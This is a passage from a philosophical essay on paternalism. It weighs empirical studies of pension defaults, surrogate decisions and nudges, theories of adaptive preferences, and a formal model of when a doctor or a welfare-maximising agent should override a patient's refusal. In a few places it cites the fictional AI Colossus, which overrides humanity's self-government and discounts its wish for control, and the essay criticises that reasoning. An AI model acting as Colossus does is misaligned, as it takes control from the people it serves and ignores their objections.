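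On the desire view, the experiments come close to directly measuring the value of choosing, at least for people who would still want to choose after thinking about it. They also imply that forcing someone to choose is bad for her if she would pay to avoid it. A hedonist will give more weight to the evidence about the nursing home and the parents, and will favour choice wherever it makes people happier.

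Chen and colleagues found that autonomy was associated with well-being even in people who said they didn't want it. This may encourage defenders of an objective list, but a hedonist can explain it just as easily, because the study measured well-being mainly by asking people how they felt about their lives. To show that choosing is good apart from being wanted or enjoyed, an experimenter would have to find someone who neither wanted it nor felt any better for it, and detect that her life was going better anyway. No questionnaire or brain scan could detect that, because nothing in her answers or her brain would show it.

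The same limit applies to the view that choosing has no value of its own. Owens and colleagues point out that people are clearly worse off when they lose money by overrating their own abilities, but that it is unclear whether they are worse off when they give up money to stay in control. A participant who sacrifices a tenth of her expected winnings to bet on herself has made an expensive mistake if control is worthless, but if it is worth having, she has given up money for something she wanted. The figures are the same in either case, so anyone who calls her irrational has already assumed that control has no value.

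The averages are of little use to the doctor. The 17% comes from students deciding who would run an imaginary project, so he can't add it to the value of his patient's refusal and see whether ten years without pain still outweighs that refusal. He also couldn't use any such figure to determine whether she has the authority to refuse.

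## Who judges a person's good better

Someone who values freedom only as a means needs to know whether people run their own lives better than others would, not how much weight to give their wish to choose. Mill thought they usually do, because they know their own feelings and circumstances, while Conly thinks they often choose the wrong means to their own ends. This part of their dispute is factual, and researchers have gathered some evidence on it.

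### Pension saving

It is hard to prove that somebody saves too little, because the right amount depends on what she wants the money for. But if a detail that shouldn't matter to her greatly changes how much she saves, she probably isn't choosing the amount that suits her best. One such detail is whether her employer enrols new employees in the pension scheme if they don't fill in the form, since they have the same options either way.

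Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American employer that began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), a pension account into which workers and usually their employers pay. Staff could still opt out or change how much they paid in. Many more new staff took part than before, and a substantial fraction kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few earlier hires had chosen.

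The two groups presumably wanted much the same things from a pension, so it is unlikely that both were choosing what was best for them. But we can't tell from this which group was mistaken. Madrian and Shea attribute the result partly to inertia and partly to workers taking the default as investment advice. A worker who follows what she thinks is advice isn't being lazy, but she is relying on her employer's judgement, and the employer may have picked the default for reasons other than to advise her.

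In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), Choi, Laibson and colleagues investigated how much of the extra saving lasts. They studied nine American firms that had each introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises a worker's contributions every year unless she objects), or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each worker, they calculated how much pension money she would have kept after leaving the firm if her investments had grown by 5% a year, then converted this into the steady saving rate that would have produced the same sum.

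On average, the automatic policies raised saving by 0.6% of income. The researchers also calculated the increase as earlier work suggested, counting only first-year contributions and assuming that 85% of workers would accept escalation, and got 2.6%. For someone earning $40,000, the two estimates amount to $240 and $1,040 a year.

The gap has several causes. Workers who had to sign up for themselves often did so later, and then raised their contributions faster than workers the firm had enrolled. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans, only 43% of workers accepted the first automatic increase, and only 29% accepted the third. Many workers left their jobs before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions. Leavers took 42% of their balances as cash, though those under 59½ usually pay a 10% tax penalty on such withdrawals. Nine firms are a small sample, and workers in other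 plans have accepted automatic increases more often. But when Choi and colleagues assumed a higher acceptance rate, the combined effect of the two policies rose only from 0.8% to 1.1% of income.

Mill could welcome these results, because they suggest that people made up much of the shortfall without being nudged. Waiting may not even have been a mistake. A new employee who might soon leave, and would then lose her employer's contributions, gains little by joining at once. The economist Taha Choukhmane has estimated that if joining, leaving or changing contributions bothers workers as much as losing $250, that is enough to explain why unenrolled workers wait and enrolled ones stay in.

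Conly could reply that the workers who cashed out their pensions undid the benefit of the nudge, so the government should use a stronger measure. Choi and colleagues cite research suggesting that if people differ enough in how strongly they favour the present, the best system would lock away much of their wealth until they retire. But some people who cash out have just lost their jobs and need the money for rent. The pension records don't show which people were in that position and which spent the money on something they later regretted.

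In one large study, credit cards and other unsecured debt offset about 20% of the extra pension saving from automatic enrolment, but employees who were enrolled automatically were also less likely to get into financial distress. This is some evidence that enrolment helped them, rather than only changing what they did. The pension studies therefore give Conly an example of people choosing badly by their own standards, but the mistake is smaller than it first seemed, and people correct part of it without help.

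### What relatives know

To justify overruling people, we have to show not only that they make mistakes but also that somebody else would probably do better. A patient's close relatives ought to be good candidates, since they know her well and usually care about her. When she can't speak for herself, hospitals ask them to make the decision she would have made.

Researchers have tested how well relatives know what a patient would want by describing an imaginary illness to the patient, asking which treatments she would choose, and asking her relative to predict her answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, covering 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them for the role, or if they had already discussed with her what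 treatment she would want.

Even the 68% figure may overstate how well the relatives knew what the patients wanted. If patients wanted the treatment in 68% of the scenarios, a stranger could have matched the relatives' score by predicting "yes" every time.

These results don't directly test who judges a patient's good better. A daughter might wrongly predict that her father would accept a ventilator but still be right that it would be good for him. Patients can also be wrong about what they would want in an illness they have never had. On the desire view, however, someone who can't predict a person's informed wishes will often misjudge that person's good.

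A doctor usually knows his patient less well than her family does, though he may have treated hundreds of people with the same illness. So he should be cautious about claiming to know what she really wants. If she is awake and refuses an operation, he can ask her. If she is unconscious, someone has to guess, and her relatives' guess may be the best available.

### What planners want for other people

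Most of the people who make paternalistic rules will never meet those affected. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied how people behave in this position. In a laboratory in Cologne, 303 participants acted as planners who decided which payments a stranger could choose between. One menu had these three options:

| | Today | In six months |
|---|---|---|
| Most patient | €0 | €15 |
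| Middle | €3 | €10 |
| Least patient | €5 | €1 |

A planner could leave all three options available or remove one or two. She could also write to the stranger or mark an option as a bad idea, so she could give advice without removing anything. Her pay didn't depend on what she did. Removing an option couldn't spare the stranger the effort of resisting temptation, because he ranked all three without knowing which were available.

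Planners removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% of planners never removed anything. In 65% of the cases where planners removed an option, they said this made the stranger better off, so most of them seem to have meant well. One wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

The planners also paid some attention to what the person they were deciding for wanted. They were stricter with people who called themselves impatient and said they often regretted their decisions than with people who were impatient and happy about it. But planners who were patient with their own money forced more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues call this "ideals-projective" paternalism, because planners act as if their own ideals were right for everybody. They distinguish it from trying to protect others from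 weaknesses the planner knows she has herself, which would have produced the opposite pattern.

The planners also wrongly assumed that other people's choices would resemble their own, so patient planners underestimated how many people their strict rules would frustrate. They expected those rules to affect about as many people as impatient planners expected their more relaxed rules to affect. This is a mistake by the planners' own standards, because even someone who disapproves of impatience needs to know how many people would otherwise choose impatiently to set the right restriction.

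The planners may still have done some good. The experiment didn't measure whether the strangers were better off, and anyone who takes the least patient option in the table gives up €14 in six months to get €5 today, which is a terrible deal unless she needs the money urgently. The planners were also ordinary participants without an official's data and training. But voters and junior officials often make paternalistic decisions too, and the same tendency appeared when participants considered real policies. Those who drank less were more willing to support higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country.

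The Cologne planners were kinder than the busybodies Mill had in mind, but kindness didn't stop them from imposing their tastes.

### Changing behaviour and raising welfare

Planners tend to judge a policy by whether people do more of what the planners wanted. That can make the policy look much more beneficial than it is. Suppose a letter about energy use persuades a family to turn down the heating and save $10. If they would have paid $6 to avoid sitting in a cold room, and the letter also makes them feel guilty, they have gained less than $4. Their neighbours may benefit from less pollution, but that isn't a gain for the family.

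Allcott and Kessler's *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2019) measured these hidden costs for letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. They worked with a gas and electricity company in New York State. About 20,000 households were eligible, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network based at MIT. Households first received some of the letters, so they knew what to expect. They then chose repeatedly between more letters and different sums of money, which showed how much they would pay to keep getting the letters or to stop them.

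The letters did raise welfare overall, once Allcott and Kessler also counted the expense of running the programme and the benefits to other people. But the usual method of evaluation overstated the gain by a factor of 3.7, because it ignored significant costs to the recipients. Sending letters only to the households where they would do the most good would have doubled the gain.

A paternalist might object to using people's own choices to measure whether a nudge helps them. If a household can't be trusted to decide how much energy to use, there seems little reason to trust it to decide whether it wants letters about energy. Some people may refuse the letters for the same reason that others avoid the scales. This objection is fair, but the paternalist then needs another measure of welfare. He can't use the fall in energy use, because he set out to discover whether using less makes people better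 off.

The average effect of a nudge can be misleading even if people do make the mistake it is meant to correct. Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, show that welfare also depends on how much people's mistakes vary. Suppose Ann and Beth both buy sugary drinks. Ann forgets about her health and overvalues each drink by $2, while Beth values them correctly. A health warning has no effect on Ann, who never reads labels, but frightens Beth into undervaluing each drink by $2. The average mistake falls from $1 to zero, and the two buy fewer drinks in total. But Ann is no better off, and Beth now makes a mistake as large as Ann's, so the total harm from their mistakes doubles.

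Variation matters even more when some mistakes are larger than others, because the harm from a mistake grows roughly with the square of its size. Someone who misjudges a drink's value by twice as much buys about twice as many drinks that she shouldn't, and on average loses about twice as much on each. If a tax on sugary drinks already offsets the average mistake, a label can help only by making people's mistakes more alike. Allcott and colleagues found in experiments that health labels on drinks and fuel-economy labels on cars reduced purchases of sugary drinks and inefficient cars, but may also have reduced welfare.

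### Which preference is the true one

Anyone who wants to correct a person's mistakes has to know what she would choose without them. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman called this a knowledge problem in 2009 and developed the argument, which extends Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, in *Escaping Paternalism* (2019). As *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) recounts it, Hayek held that market prices can bring together knowledge scattered among many people, which a central planner can't do. But prices reflect what people actually buy, and a paternalist who thinks they are buying the wrong things needs to know what they would buy without their biases.

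This is especially difficult when a person's preferences conflict. Economists often describe someone who favours the present with this formula, in which *u* is how much she enjoys each period:

*value = u(now) + β × [δ × u(next period) + δ² × u(the one after) + …]*

The number δ is her ordinary discount for waiting. The number β, which is below 1, further reduces the weight of everything that isn't happening now.

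Suppose δ is 1 and β is 0.7, and a woman can give up 10 units of enjoyment next year to gain 13 the year after. Today, both amounts are in the future, so she multiplies each by 0.7, compares a loss of 7 with a gain of 9.1, and plans to save. When next year arrives, the loss is immediate and counts as 10, while the gain still counts as 9.1, so she spends the money instead.

Economists who study such cases commonly treat β as a bias and δ as part of her true preferences. On that assumption, her plan to save was right and her decision to spend was a mistake. Rizzo and Whitman ask what justifies this assumption. She gave up nothing by making the plan, and people often resolve to be better than they want to be. When she decided to spend the money, she had a clearer idea of what saving it would involve. Her behaviour shows that she had both preferences at different times, but not which one she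 should follow.

Economists distinguish the pull of immediate rewards from impatience in general, but the Cologne planners seem to have disapproved of both. Some of the menus delayed every payment by a week, so no option offered money immediately. If planners had wanted only to protect people from the pull of immediate rewards, they would have restricted these menus less than the others. They restricted them slightly more, although the difference was small enough to be chance.

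A paternalist can sometimes find out which of two conflicting preferences a person sides with. If the woman asks her employer to deduct the money before she can spend it, she has sided with her plan to save. If she says every year that she wishes she had saved, that is weaker evidence, because people also regret working too hard and enjoying themselves too little. Often there is no conflict. Mill's man on the damaged bridge, for instance, does not want to fall into the river, and he has no competing preference.

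Rizzo and Whitman point out that even a planner who knows a person's true preference must also know how large her bias is and what she already does about it. She may have set up a monthly transfer to a savings account because she knows that she overspends. If the government then corrects for the same weakness, she could end up saving too much. A planner who looks only at the first year could easily overestimate the problem, as the workers who caught up on their pensions show.

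The knowledge problem raises the standard of evidence for interference, especially for planners who want to influence many people with different aims, but it doesn't prove that interference always fails. A doctor doesn't need to know a patient's exact preferences to see that she would be better off without a tumour, if nothing else about her life would change.

### Doing nothing

Thaler and Sunstein can reply that an employer who doesn't enrol staff automatically has made staying out the default, and that workers may accept it as passively as they would accept enrolment. If the employer doesn't know their true preferences, he doesn't know that staying out suits them either.

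An employer could avoid setting a pension default by making every new employee tick yes or no. That would suit those who have a view, though others might tick a box at random or resent having to decide. If he does need a default, he should compare how each option affects the workers it doesn't suit. A worker who was enrolled but didn't want a pension can opt out, though she may have to pay a penalty to get her money back early. One who wanted a pension but never joined can join later, but she can't recover the employer's contributions she missed. The better default depends on how many workers of each kind he has and how quickly they correct the error.

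This reply is a much better defense of defaults than of bans, because the employer has to do something with a blank form, but nobody has to outlaw cigarettes. A doctor has to decide for a patient who arrives unconscious, since treating her and leaving her alone both have consequences she hasn't chosen. But if she is awake and has refused treatment, the reply doesn't justify overriding her, because she has made the choice herself and he isn't choosing a default by leaving her alone.

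### Decisions that favour each side

An expert's advantage is usually knowledge of facts, which he can often share. A patient has more trouble passing on what Mill thought she knows best, her own feelings and circumstances. The relatives in the studies did no better after discussing treatment with the patients, which suggests that conversation conveys this kind of knowledge poorly. So when there is time to inform a person, letting her decide usually makes use of both the expert's knowledge and her own.

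The case for overruling someone is stronger when information wouldn't help, either because they have no time to take it in or because they would understand it but fail to act on it. It is also stronger when nearly everyone wants the same thing. Nearly everyone wants a kettle that won't electrocute them, and few people can inspect the wiring, so a regulator can reasonably ban unsafe kettles. Pension saving partly fits. Most people want some income in old age, and by the time they find out that they saved too little, it is too late to learn from the mistake. But they differ in how much they need and how soon they need it, which favours a default they can opt out of over a compulsory rule.

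People are better placed than outsiders to judge their own good when aims differ from person to person and they can learn from experience. Someone choosing a career can discover that she hates the work and change jobs, while a planner must rely on averages or on what he would enjoy himself. Outsiders are also poor judges of whether someone should marry, follow a religion or climb mountains, since these choices depend so much on what that person cares about. When outsiders don't know this, they are likely to assume she shares their tastes.

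The refused operation involves both kinds of knowledge. The doctor knows more about the likely results, but he has already explained them, and the remaining question is how much the patient minds the operation compared with the pain. He might still say that she can't imagine ten years of pain. That is a good reason to introduce her to people who have lived with it, including some who refused the operation. Their experience could show that she is underestimating the pain. But if some of them are glad they refused, he has no obvious way to predict better than she can whether she will be glad too.

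## Whether the wish for freedom may be removed instead of met

If the doctor can't predict whether his patient will be glad she had the operation, he might try to make sure she is. Suppose he has a drug that would permanently end her wish to make medical decisions for herself. She would then agree to whatever he advised, and he would never have to override her. If a forced operation harms her only by frustrating that wish, it is hard to see how it could harm her once the wish is gone.

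Colossus expects something similar to happen to humanity. In a speech that *Evil AI @ The Movies* quotes, it predicts that people will come to regard it "not only with respect and awe, but with love". It thinks people will defend it out of self-interest once they have seen what it can do for them, and it doesn't propose to drug anyone.

The government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) tries to keep people from wanting freedom. It grows them in bottles, plays slogans to them as children while they sleep, and hands out a drug called soma for any unhappiness that remains. Nurses give lower-caste babies electric shocks when they reach for books or flowers, so that they grow up disliking both. When Bernard Marx asks Lenina Crowne whether she wishes she were free, she says she doesn't know what he means, because she is already free to have a wonderful time. Only Bernard and a few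 others miss liberty. One of them is John, who grew up outside this society and claims the right to be unhappy.

### Why some theories approve

A hedonist can object to the electric shocks, or argue that Lenina would be happier in some other society. But he can't say her life is worse just because she has no wish for liberty, any more than he could object to a happy life in the experience machine.

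A simple desire view, which counts how many of a person's wishes come true and how strong they are, gives much the same result. Suppose the patient's wish to decide has a strength of 10 and her wish to be free of pain has a strength of 6. If we subtract the strength of her frustrated wishes from that of her satisfied ones, respecting her refusal scores 10 − 6 = 4, and forcing the operation on her scores 6 − 10 = −4. Giving her the drug and then operating scores 6, because the drug removes her wish to decide and the operation satisfies her wish to be free of pain. So the view ranks this option highest.

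She presumably also wishes not to be drugged. That counts against giving her the drug, but she has this wish only until the drug works, and years of satisfied wishes could outweigh it.

Derek Parfit showed that the simple view goes wrong even when nobody takes anything away. He imagines someone who makes you addicted to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure and is always available. You wake every morning with a very strong desire for it, which you satisfy at once. The simple view absurdly implies that the addiction makes your life much better. Parfit's remedy is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, and most people would prefer a life without the addiction. This remedy works less well for the patient, because her drug would change these preferences too. She now prefers a life in which she makes her own decisions, but afterwards she would prefer one in which her doctor makes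 them.

### Elster's fox

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, argued that we can't judge the satisfaction of a wish without knowing how the wish arose. In his chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), he takes up the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If only the fox's wants matter, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to cite his indifference as a reason for giving them to somebody else. Elster calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has unconsciously adjusted it to what is available.

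According to the preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, adaptive preferences cause two problems for anyone who aims to satisfy desires. First, if people adapted to everything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their desires to decide what to do. Second, the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach would still have been better off if we had given them to him.

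Someone who changes her mind under a new ruler may have learned something rather than adapted in this way. Elster's example is a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he lives there. If he would still prefer the city after returning to the farm, he has probably learned what city life is like, but if he would switch back, he has probably just got used to wherever he is. Similarly, if people who escaped Colossus's rule after 20 years soon valued self-government again, their love for Colossus was probably adaptive. But a lasting change doesn't prove that someone has learned something, since addiction can also change what people want irreversibly, and so could Huxley's conditioning.

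Elster proposes another check. If someone wants a thing and knows she is free to have it or not, a lack of alternatives can't be what made her want it. We should therefore trust people's love for Colossus more if they could switch it off. Elster admits that a want that passes this check may still have another disreputable cause. Lenina, for example, could perhaps refuse her soma, but she has heard since childhood that she should take it.

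Elster condemns manipulation outright, including a ruler's deliberate attempts to make his subjects love him. But following the historian Paul Veyne, he doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Subjects mostly adapt because permanent frustration is unbearable, and a ruler who visibly tries to win their devotion tends to spoil the effect. This is some reassurance about ordinary tyrants, but not about a government that can start shaping people as embryos.

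### What is wrong with adapting

Elster's main argument that satisfaction isn't everything uses the example of the Industrial Revolution. He imagines villagers before it who had modest wants and a total satisfaction of 100. Their grandchildren in the towns were richer but wanted much more, so their satisfaction was only 80, though they would have hated to go back. Someone who maximises satisfaction must say that industry was a mistake. Elster disagrees because the townspeople's wants were no longer reduced to match what they could get, and he thinks a large gain in autonomy must sometimes be worth a small loss of welfare. If only satisfaction mattered, he says, we could solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers.

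A hedonist can reply that tranquillisers usually leave people dull, ill or dependent, and that we may be imagining those effects when we recoil from the idea of using them. Elster's argument also assumes that autonomy matters apart from satisfaction, so it can't persuade anyone who denies this. He never manages to define autonomy. He lists ways in which wants can go wrong and treats the rest as autonomous. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say why adaptation damages it.

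The definition matters because some adjustment seems admirable. A Stoic who can't have the grapes may deliberately train himself to enjoy his bread instead. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy. He suggests that it differs from what the fox does because it is conscious. But people acquire most of their preferences without noticing, including their preference for sleep at the end of the day, and nobody thinks that acting on that preference violates their autonomy.

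Colburn proposes that a preference isn't a person's own if its real explanation *has* to be hidden from her. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats thinking they simply fancy some. If they knew the flashes were the only reason, they would have to find another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Likewise, the fox couldn't sincerely believe the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. But the Stoic knows exactly why he prefers bread, and knowing this doesn't weaken his preference.

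This explains the fox well, but it may not cover the doctor's drug. The doctor could tell the patient afterwards exactly what he had done, and she might remain perfectly content. Colburn's account allows for this, since he treats the absence of hidden influence as necessary for autonomy but doesn't claim that it is sufficient.

### Reasonable and unreasonable adjustment

Martha Nussbaum used the idea of adaptive preferences to criticise development policies based only on what poor people say they want. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes women in a desert region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to compare their lives with other people's. A survey of their wishes before the programme would have given little reason to provide clean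 water.

Unlike the fox, these women may never have wanted anything better, so they had no earlier wish to give up. Nussbaum therefore relies less than Elster on the history of a preference. She lists what every person should be able to do and be, including being well nourished and planning her own life, and asks whether someone has adjusted to lacking one of these. She doesn't object to all adjustment. A child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off.

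Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes them from irrational ones by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. A climber who develops arthritis and takes up chess can know that she would never have done so with healthy knees, and still be right to care about chess now. Many disabled people likewise say that their lives go well. An outsider who attributes this to adaptation can use that explanation to ignore anything they say.

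But reflection can also go wrong. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes, but has learned to think that a good wife would want to and tries to get rid of her reluctance. Her reluctance seems more her own than the obedience she endorses on reflection. This is the problem of origins again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that checking each judgement with a further one could go on for ever.

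Even when adjusting is reasonable, it doesn't excuse whoever made it necessary. Suppose a thief takes a woman's bicycle, and after a month of walking to work she finds she prefers walking. She is sensible to make the best of things, but the thief still shouldn't have taken the bicycle. If Colossus's subjects learn to enjoy their gardens and stop thinking about politics, Bruckner may be right that this is rational, but that doesn't give Colossus a reason to put them in that position.

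### Approval after the fact

Gerald Dworkin, who criticised Mill's ban on paternalism, describes parental interference as a wager that the child will eventually recognise that the restrictions were wise. Parents can't wait for small children to agree, because small children can't put off pleasures for long or judge their own future interests. Dworkin intends the wager to limit parents' power. A father who makes his daughter brush her teeth can expect her to see the point one day, but he can't expect that if he forbids her to have friends.

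But parents can influence how the wager turns out. A father who keeps his daughter from all other children and tells her daily that outsiders are wicked may well earn her gratitude. Her gratitude is then no evidence that he was right, because he would have got it either way. If two sects could each bring her up to be grateful, we also couldn't use her future gratitude to decide which of them should raise her. Similarly, Elster says that unanimous agreement in politics counts for little unless people reached it in an acceptable way.

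People's agreement with an interference can count even if the interference helped to produce it. A woman who is glad that her parents made her learn to read owes that opinion partly to her reading. But reading also gave her access to books that attack her parents, her school and compulsory education. If she has read some of them and is still grateful, her approval counts for something.

A person can also be grateful for a result without approving of how it came about. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded Dax Cowart and burned most of his body. His doctors treated him for months while he begged them to stop. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy to be alive, but he insisted for the rest of his life that the doctors should have let him refuse treatment. The patient might say the same after a successful operation, and the doctor couldn't answer her objection by pointing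 out how well she felt.

### Three tests

Given these difficulties, we could decide whether a change in someone's wants is acceptable by asking what she wants now, what she will want afterwards, or what she would want if she knew how the change had come about. The table shows the usual answer to each question.

| Change | Does she want it now? | Will she be glad afterwards? | Would she accept it, knowing how it happened? |
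|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that ends the patient's wish to decide | No | Yes | Depends when we ask |
| School for a reluctant child | No | Usually | Usually |
| Treatment for addiction | Depends on the day | Usually | Usually |
| Indoctrination of an adult | No | Yes | Often not |

Going by what a person wants now would protect the patient from the drug and the adult from the sect. But it would also let a six-year-old stay away from school. An addict may beg for treatment on Monday and walk out on Tuesday, so the answer depends on which day we choose, unless she asked on Monday to be kept in treatment even if she changed her mind. The test would also stop us from undoing indoctrination that has already succeeded, since a devoted member of a sect doesn't want anyone to change her mind.

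A person's later wishes are a better guide for the child and the addict, because each will probably see her own interests more clearly by then. The weakness of this test is that any change passes if it alters the person's wishes thoroughly enough. The drug passes because it removes the wish that would have made her object, and a sect that leaves its members with no doubts does better than one that leaves them with some.

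The remaining test, whether a change of mind survives learning how it was brought about, explains much of what separates a school from a sect. A former pupil can learn how her teachers taught her arithmetic without doubting that seven eights are fifty-six. A recovering alcoholic usually knows how the clinic reduced her craving, and is glad that it did. But if a convert learns that the sect kept her short of sleep and invented its miracles, she may well lose her faith. Parts of schooling can fail the test too, for instance if a pupil discovers that her history books left out her country's massacres.

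The patient's answer depends on whether we ask her before or after she takes the drug. She refuses if the doctor explains everything beforehand, but if he explains it afterwards, she may say she is relieved to be rid of a wish that caused her so much trouble. She can reason as well as ever, but she no longer has the concern that would have made the information matter to her. A careful enough sect could do the same by teaching its members that the leader deceives people out of love.

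Giving her earlier answer priority would protect her, but it would also seem to give priority to the child's refusal to go to school. We can treat the two differently because the child can't yet judge what school is for, whereas the patient understands what she is refusing. Schooling and addiction treatment also tend to leave people better able to question what was done to them, and the drug doesn't. Someone who thinks the wish to decide is only a troublesome feeling will reply that the drug has cured her of it, much as a clinic cures a craving. We can't use the tests to show that this view of the wish is wrong, only that her later contentment doesn't prove it right.

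The test can also reject a preference that had nothing wrong with it, because learning where a preference came from can spoil it. A woman who realises that she likes jazz only because an old boyfriend did may go off it, though he never manipulated her. Nor does passing the test give anyone permission to change what a person wants. If the patient would have accepted the change, the doctor can explain it and ask her, and on the view that she has authority over her own life, he has to. If she asks for the drug herself because she is tired of worrying about medical decisions, she is doing roughly what the Stoic does.

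The babies in *Brave New World* are too young to consent to their conditioning, but every other upbringing also shapes children without their consent. The babies don't yet wish for freedom, so the conditioning doesn't frustrate that wish, and they will be glad of it later. Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a right to an open future, which means that adults shouldn't close off important choices before she is old enough to make them. On that view, the nurses wrong the babies by conditioning them never to want to read. A hedonist would ask only whether they will be happier without books.

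## What a welfare-maximising agent would do

A hedonist would answer that question by estimating how happy the babies would be with and without books, then choosing the happier life. A welfare-maximising agent always does what it expects to produce the most welfare. Any such agent reasons in roughly the same way as the hedonist, but what it adds up depends on what it thinks welfare is. So, given the same evidence and good will, a doctor should perform the refused operation according to some views of welfare but not others.

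### When to override one person

Suppose the agent is the patient's doctor. His decision depends on six quantities:

- *q* is the chance that he is right when he and the patient disagree.
- *G* is what she gains from the operation if he is right.
- *L* is what she loses by it if he is wrong.
- *f* is the frustration she feels at being overruled.
- *s* is the wider cost, such as the practice in deciding that she misses and the trust that other patients lose.
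- *a* is the intrinsic value of deciding for herself.

He should override her refusal when

*qG − (1 − q)L > f + s + a*

The left side is the expected net benefit of the operation itself. The right side is the harm of forcing it on her, which she and others suffer whether or not he is right. Rearranging the condition shows how sure he has to be: *q* must be greater than *(L + f + s + a) / (G + L)*.

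Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrations. Let *G* and *L* both be 10, *f* be 2 and *s* be 1. If deciding has no intrinsic value, the doctor should operate when 20*q* − 10 is more than 3, so *q* must be above 0.65. If deciding is worth 4 in itself, *q* must be above 0.85. He might also be able to remove the frustration, by operating in secret or by changing what she wants. The table shows how likely he must be to be right in each case.

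| | She feels the frustration | He abolishes the frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding has no intrinsic value (*a* = 0) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Deciding has intrinsic value (*a* = 4) | 0.85 | 0.75 |

*q* is easy to overestimate because a doctor who is usually right is right less often when a patient disagrees with him. Suppose that doctors judge correctly whether an operation is worth having in 90% of cases and patients do so in 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 26 of every 100 cases, and the doctor will be right in 18 of those and the patient in 8, so *q* is about 0.69, not 0.9. That is enough to justify overriding her if *a* is 0, but not if *a* is 4. If patients were right in 85% of cases, *q* would fall to about 0.61, and the doctor should not override her even if deciding had no value of its own.

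The condition also compares overriding the patient only with doing nothing, but the doctor can keep talking to her. If *q* is 0.8 and *a* is 0, forcing the operation on her would be worth 16 − 10 − 3 = 3. He could instead spend a month explaining his reasons, with an even chance of changing her mind if he is right and no chance if he is wrong. The month would then be worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, minus any pain she has during it, so talking is better than force if that pain is less than 1.

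If she still refuses at the end of the month, he should be less sure that he is right than he was at the start, because refusing after a month of good arguments is some evidence that she knows something he doesn't. Out of ten patients like her, he was right about eight, and four of those eight have now agreed. He is right about only four of the six who still refuse, so *q* has fallen from 0.8 to 0.67.

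Higher stakes make the doctor's case stronger. If *G* and *L* are both 100 and the other numbers stay the same, he needs a *q* of only 0.535, even when *a* is 4. A fixed value for choosing would therefore protect people well in small matters but badly in large ones, the reverse of what most defenders of autonomy want. They can answer that deciding about ten years of one's life is worth far more than deciding about lunch. If the frustration, the wider costs and the value of deciding also grow tenfold, the doctor again needs a *q* of 0.85.

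### What each theory counts

A hedonist sets *a* at zero and counts *f* in full. Someone who values freedom only as a means also sets *a* at zero, but usually expects *q* to be lower and *s* higher than the doctor thinks. Someone who puts autonomy on an objective list of goods sets *a* above zero, even when the patient feels nothing.

These theories may have much the same implications for an ordinary doctor, who can't hide an operation and whose patients get very angry if overridden. They differ most for an agent that is good at managing feelings. In the example, a hedonist who can abolish frustration may override anyone when he is more than 55% sure, while someone who thinks deciding is worth 4 would still have to be more than 75% sure.

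None of these theories allows an agent to set both *a* and *f* at zero, as Colossus does. Suppose a doctor does this with a patient who will feel the full frustration, and *q* is 0.6. He expects a gain of 2 for her from the operation and a loss of only 1 from overriding her, so he goes ahead. The actual loss is 3, so he has made things worse. Even if he thinks poorly of her frustration, he has to count it unless he prevents it.

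### How to count a wish once

On the desire view, the patient's wish to decide counts because she has it, and frustrating it harms her even if she never finds out. So neither *f* nor *a* quite describes what she loses. It is better to replace both with one number for the strength of her wish not to be overruled.

Suppose she would give up a benefit worth 6 to keep the decision, 2 of it to avoid the experience of being overruled and 4 because she wants to decide for its own sake. With wider costs of 1, the doctor needs a *q* above 0.85 to override her. The 6 already includes her frustration and the intrinsic value of deciding, so subtracting either again would count it twice. If he subtracts another 2 for her frustration, the threshold rises to 0.95. If he subtracts a further 4 for the intrinsic value of deciding, it rises above 1, and even an infallible doctor could never override her.

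He can also count her wish to decide twice without noticing. Suppose he estimates *G* by asking what she would want, all things considered, if she were fully informed. Her answer already takes into account how much she minds being overruled, so if he then subtracts something for this on the right side, he counts it again. To use the condition properly, he has to restrict *G* and *L* to the results of the operation, such as pain and mobility, and count her wish to decide separately.

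If autonomy is on an objective list of what makes a life go well, the humiliation (*f*) and the loss of control (*a*) are separate losses. Including both therefore doesn't count the same loss twice.

On the desire view, operating in secret removes only the 2 for the experience, since the patient's wish to decide is still frustrated. The doctor would have to be more than 75% sure, as on the objective-list view. On the simplest version of the desire view, a drug that ended her wish would also remove the other 4, which is why defenders of the view care so much about tests for acceptable changes in what people want.

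### Why authority isn't a large number

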